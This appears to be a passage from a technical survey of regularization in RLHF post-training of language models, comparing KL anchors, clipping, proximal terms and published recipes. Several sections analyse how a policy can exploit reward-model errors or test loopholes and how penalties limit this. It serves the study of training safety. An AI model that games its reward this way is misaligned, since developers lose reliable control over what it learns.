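Ordinary RLHF also needs the original model, so it already has most of the overhead of a fixed anchor. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a second copy takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If training changes only a small add-on, the program can recover the original model by switching the add-on off, so it needs no second copy.

A proximal term needs little extra memory if the responses come from π_t, because the program can save each token's probability during generation instead of keeping a copy of π_t. For 512 responses of 256 tokens, these probabilities take about half a megabyte. Designs whose proximal center is a different model need more memory. Nash Prox, for example, has to store its moving average of recent parameters as well as the original model.

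The original model must also process each response once to compute its log probabilities. By the usual estimate, this forward pass takes a third as much arithmetic as a training pass, which runs both forward and backward through the network. Generating the response takes about as much arithmetic as the original model's pass, so with one training pass per response, the original model's pass adds about a quarter to the total. It adds a smaller fraction to the running time, because generation produces tokens one at a time and is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved.

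Sampling from a geometric mixture takes more computation because both models must run at every token. Generating one response from the current policy and one from the mixture takes three model evaluations per token position, instead of the two needed for self-play. The sampling software must also combine the two models' predictions at each token. Zhang and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason for INPO to sample only from the current model. EGPO also avoids the mixture, but each update needs two gradient steps, and the program must keep the weights from before the provisional step so that it can return to them.

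He and colleagues provide the only measured times in these four studies. They ran each method on two GPUs for the helpfulness task.

| Method | Minutes per batch |
|---|---|
| PPO | 14.10 |
| GRPO | 12.85 |
| RLOO | 12.69 |
| DAR | 12.54 |
| Repeated supervised fine-tuning on the best of four responses | 11.79 |

DAR takes no longer than methods with only a fixed KL penalty. It takes 6 percent longer than the supervised method, but the anchor accounts for only part of the extra time, because DAR makes four gradient updates per batch and the supervised method makes one. PPO is slower partly because it trains a separate value model with 1.5 billion parameters.

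Tuning the penalty coefficients can take more computation than calculating the penalties. He and colleagues list five candidate coefficients for PPO and six for GRPO. DAR has four values of β and five of α, or 20 combinations, and Dual-PPO has 25, so a full search would take about three to five times as many training runs. Zhang and colleagues avoided the second search by fixing τ at a third of the proximal weight and trying five values of that weight. This saves computation but gives up the main practical benefit of separate terms, because changing the step size also changes the strength of the anchor.

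## What published training recipes do

Published recipes for large models have moved away from penalizing distance from a fixed original model. Most still limit the size of each update, but several well-documented models of 2026 trained without any penalty toward the original model, and other recipes change the penalty's target during training. Huang and colleagues find little consensus among leading open models even on which objective to optimize. This evidence comes from open-weight models and academic projects because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training objectives.

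*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a recipe for research agents, keep both the penalty for moving away from a fixed original model and the restraint on steps from a recent policy. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for mathematical reasoning, dropped the fixed-model penalty, as did *GLM-5* (2026) and the tool-use recipe in *DeepTool* (2026). According to Huang and colleagues, ProRL and DeepSeek's reasoning models keep a KL penalty but reset its reference. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty measured only from the recent policy. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), Zhang and Ba measure the penalty from a moving average of the model's parameters.

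| Recipe | Limit on a single update | KL penalty toward a reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | clipping, plus a filter on outdated failures | yes; weight varies by domain, weak or 0 for mathematics |
| Marco DeepResearch | clipping | yes |
| DAPO | clipping | no |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | clipping at 0.8 and 1.28, plus a mismatch filter | no |
| DeepTool | clipping | no; coefficient 0.0 |
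| ProRL, DeepSeek-R1 | clipping | yes; reference resets periodically |
| Kimi K2.5 | squared log-ratio penalty, plus a token mask | no |
| EMA Policy Gradient | same as GRPO | yes; reference is a moving average |

The reference model in a published KL term is not necessarily fixed. Lambert notes in *Regularization* that it is usually the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reward training.

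### Clipping compared with a KL proximal term

Clipping bounds the policy ratio only inside the objective, and the policy's actual ratio can move outside the clipping range. The ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch, not with the reference policy. Descriptions of clipping often overstate what it does. DeepTool, for example, says that clipping "bounds the policy ratio" and so prevents excessive deviation from the reference policy.

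Once the probability ratio of a token with a positive advantage passes the usual clipping limit of 1.2, gradients from other tokens can still push it to 1.5 or 3, and clipping doesn't bring it back. A KL proximal term adds a gradient that pushes the ratio back toward 1, in proportion to the ratio's logarithm.

Even if every token stayed within the limits, the whole response would not. If a thousand tokens each become 1.2 times as likely, the response becomes e^182 times as likely. The limits also reset with each batch, so over a hundred batches a token can become 83 million times as likely, rising by a factor of 1.2 each time, if its starting probability is low enough.

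The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to two in a million exceeds the limit, although the policy has barely changed. A token whose probability falls from 90 to 73 percent stays within it, although 17 percentage points have moved to other tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a 2026 method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, that instead ignores a token when the estimated difference between the two policies' probabilities is too large, whatever their ratio.

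Like a KL proximal term, clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling. DeepTool gives a simplified objective for one update per batch, where the probability ratio is always 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.0 as well, only the learning rate limits such an update. GLM-5's reasoning stage used "entirely on-policy" training. If that means one update per batch, its clipping limits never took effect.

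Developers generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. GLM-5's training recipe discards a token's gradient if the two programs' probabilities for that token differ by more than a factor of 2. Lambert argues that for agents that use tools over many turns, drift from the policy that generated the data now causes more training failures than drift from the original model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instability increased beyond 10 turns and did not occur below 5.

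### Recipes that keep both restraints

A KL penalty toward a reference is still the most common form of regularization in RLHF, according to Lambert. The first RLHF paper on language models, from 2019, set a target for the divergence and adjusted the coefficient by up to 2 percent per update to reach it. Most developers now choose a small constant coefficient, such as the 0.05 in open-instruct, an open training library, which fixes the penalty per unit of divergence rather than the amount of divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.05 allows a response to become up to about 490 million times as likely as it was under the reference, so even recipes that keep the penalty get little protection against rare harmful responses.

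The usual form of GRPO weakens that protection further because its KL term has the wrong gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the term's pull on a sampled response with the true penalty's pull. The true pull is the coefficient times log(π/μ), and GRPO's is the coefficient times 1 − μ/π. The two are nearly equal close to the original model, but GRPO's never exceeds the coefficient. For a response 100 times as common as it was originally, the true multiplier is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. For one 100 times rarer, they are −4.6 and −99, and a pull as strong as GRPO's can destabilize training.

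GRPO's estimate of the divergence is correct on average. But differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(μ‖π), with the two policies in the opposite order, as Zhang and Ba also note. This changes the final policy. If a whole response counts as one choice, maximizing expected reward minus β · KL(μ‖π) gives

π(y) = β · μ(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy has no cap of exp(R/β). Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. At a coefficient of 0.25, the standard penalty lets the exploit reach 0.0055 percent. With the order reversed it reaches 75 percent, because the pull never exceeds 0.25 and the exploit keeps growing until its reward is only 0.25 above average.

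The reversed penalty better preserves existing behavior. In this example, it guarantees that every response keeps at least 20 percent of its original probability, while the standard penalty guarantees only 1.8 percent. A developer who mainly wants to keep the model's existing skills might reasonably prefer the reversed penalty, but it is the wrong choice for limiting a rare exploit.

DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the gradient by multiplying each token's KL estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. DeepSeek says this improves stability, because the old version gave unbounded weight to tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference model. The correction also restores a pull toward the reference that grows as a token becomes more likely than it was under the reference.

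GRPO still differs from the fixed-anchor objective because it penalizes each token only for that token's own divergence from the original model. A word that leads into text the original model would never write therefore gets no extra penalty. PPO puts the penalty in the reward, so it also penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens that follow. Zhang and Ba recommend GRPO's token-level penalty for reasoning, where responses are long and rewards reliable, but acknowledge that PPO's version matches the stated objective.

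DeepSeek-V3.2 also adds a filter to its clipping. The filter drops a response with a below-average reward if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. The filter is needed because PPO's clipping removes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage only when the token's probability ratio has fallen below the lower limit. If the ratio has risen instead, the gradient grows in proportion to it.

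### Why developers drop the fixed penalty

Lambert's main explanation for removing the penalty is that programs can now check many rewards. A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, but a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct has far fewer errors, so the penalty is less necessary. Developers also expect faster learning without it. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) says that others made similar choices because they wanted the policy to change more.

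The theory for fixed rewards supports the first reason, within limits. With a pass-or-fail reward, exact updates make no response more than 1/p times as common as it was under the original model, where p is that model's chance of passing. This holds even without a fixed anchor. But a test can have loopholes, and a response that exploits one gets the same reward as an honest solution. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct solution earns as much reward as one that keeps the original variety, and real training can drift toward repeating one solution.

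DeepSeek-V3.2 only partly fits the distinction between learned and checkable rewards. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. Training combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so adjusting the penalty by domain makes it possible to keep it where a learned model supplies the reward.

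Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 without a penalty toward the original model, both on tasks with checkable answers, which are scored by rules, and on general tasks, which language models score on qualities such as helpfulness. To discourage exploitation, Moonshot scores responses with several alternative sets of criteria. GLM-5's general stage similarly combines rules with two kinds of learned reward, because one kind is easier to exploit and the other is noisier. These measures are meant to make the reward harder to exploit, but they don't limit how far the policy can move if they fail.

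The most useful ablation comes from TMax. Lambert, one of its developers, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the coefficient to zero. The ablation does not show whether a two-term design could have avoided the collapses while reducing the reward less, because he reports comparing only a small penalty with none.

Most other evidence comes from recipes that changed several things at once. DAPO removed the KL penalty and also changed its clipping. GLM-5 combined removing the penalty with a mismatch filter, new data and a different model architecture, so its benchmark scores cannot show the effect of any one change.

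Developers also rarely publish how far their models drifted. Lambert describes one exception, a run in which GRPO trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a KL coefficient of zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward rose while the divergence from the original model increased and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. In a study that Lambert summarizes, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that training on the policy's own responses tends to find solutions close to the starting model. This tendency in ordinary runs doesn't guarantee that every run will stay close.

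### Preserving skills without a constant anchor

The penalty serves to preserve a model's existing skills as well as to prevent exploitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's divergence from its original version, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot of older tasks, with an R² of 0.96. Removing the penalty can therefore damage skills even when the reward is correct.

GLM-5 reports that training for one objective after another can degrade earlier abilities, and it adds a final stage to recover them. In this stage, the final checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The model writes a response to a prompt from one teacher's training set, and each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. Training on this advantage follows the gradient of a token-level KL penalty toward the teacher, with no reward. GLM-5 therefore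 drops regularization during reasoning training and uses only regularization in the final stage. The teachers include checkpoints that were trained without an anchor, so this stage can recover skills but cannot restore a limit on divergence from the original model.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an anchor during training but applies it only to correct responses, so the model is free to change how it distributes incorrect ones. Ideally, training would end at the original model restricted to responses that pass the test. With a pass-or-fail reward, a standard fixed penalty approaches the same distribution as its coefficient shrinks toward zero. The method therefore removes the limit that a larger coefficient puts on reward while protecting the variety of correct answers, but it also treats an exploit that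 passes the test as correct.

### Resets and moving averages

ProRL is the main example of a recipe that kept a KL penalty after others dropped it. Liu and colleagues say that periodic resets solved the performance problem that led DAPO to remove the penalty, and they credit the penalty with preventing overfitting and keeping long runs stable. ProRL uses half the squared log ratio as its KL loss, whose gradient is correct when the responses come from the current policy.

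If updates are exact and the reward is fixed, training for K stages and resetting the anchor to the current policy between them gives the same policy as training once against the original anchor with the coefficient divided by K. For example, ten stages at 0.05 are equivalent to one at 0.005. The published coefficient controls drift within a single stage, so readers also need the number of resets to work out the total drift allowed.

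EMA Policy Gradient makes the reset continuous. After each update, the anchor's parameters become m times their old values plus (1 − m) times the model's current parameters. At m = 1, the anchor never moves. At m = 0.99, the original parameters have a weight of 37 percent after 100 updates and 0.7 percent after 500.

Zhang and Ba approximate the training dynamics by assuming that the reward gradient and the policy's sensitivity to its parameters change slowly. In any one direction, let k be the learning rate times the KL coefficient times that sensitivity. Training is stable if k is below 1 + m, and free of oscillation if k is at most m. Their equations also imply that the model eventually moves at a fraction

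(1 − m) / (1 − m + k)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. With m = 0.99 and k = 0.01, it moves at half speed. With m = 1 the speed falls to zero, which is what a fixed anchor is for. For any smaller m, a moving average slows the drift but never stops it. Nash Prox avoids this by using its moving average only for the proximal term and keeping the original model as a separate anchor.

Zhang and Ba report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 53.9 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 50.8 percent under GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search engine rose from 29.7 to 45.8 percent on HotpotQA and from 12.8 to 34.7 percent on Bamboogle. However, they also replaced GRPO's KL estimate with one that calculates the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples from the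 rest. The results combine the effects of both changes, so we cannot tell from them how much the moving anchor contributed.

### Kimi's update

The Kimi models regularize only toward the recent policy. Kimi K2.5's objective subtracts a multiple of the squared log ratio between each token's current and previous probabilities. For small changes, the average of this square is about twice the KL divergence, so the penalty acts as a proximal term. Moonshot also masks the reward gradient of any token whose log ratio falls outside a set interval, and reports that this mask is essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

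Unlike PPO's clipping, Kimi's mask does not depend on the sign of the advantage. If a token with positive advantage has become much less likely, PPO keeps its gradient, which pushes the probability back up. Kimi's mask removes that gradient, so only the squared penalty pushes the probability back up.

The earlier Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a regression without the mask. An exact proximal step makes log(π_{t+1}/π_t) equal to ηr − log Z, where Z is the average of exp(ηr) over responses from π_t. Estimating Z from a few samples is unreliable, so Moonshot replaced log Z with η times the average reward and fitted the policy by least squares. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, prove that the substitution changes the update even with unlimited data. The result is the exact solution to a problem with a second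 penalty, proportional to

χ²(π‖π_t) = E_{π_t}[(π/π_t − 1)²].

This penalty, the chi-squared divergence, grows faster than KL when a response becomes much more common. Its weight also adapts to the rewards. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time and the proximal weight, 1/η, is 0.05. An exact KL step would leave two failures in 100 million. Kimi's update raises the success rate to about 90 percent, and the added penalty accounts for over three-quarters of the total penalty. If the policy starts at 50 percent, Kimi's update leaves about two failures in 100,000. The added penalty therefore restrains the update most when the policy rarely succeeds and has few good examples to learn from.

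The approximation is also less sensitive to small samples. With eight responses and a 10 percent success rate, the seven responses compared with a correct one are all wrong 48 percent of the time. The estimate of log Z is then 0, although the true value is 17.7. The average reward is also estimated as 0, instead of 0.1, but this error shifts Kimi's regression target by only 2. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Xu and colleagues found that the method was more stable and performed better than GRPO.

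Both penalties penalize distance from π_t, so the extra regularization does not replace a fixed anchor. If an exploit scores highest, Kimi's update moves the policy toward it more slowly than an exact KL step would, but the objective does not prevent the policy from reaching it.
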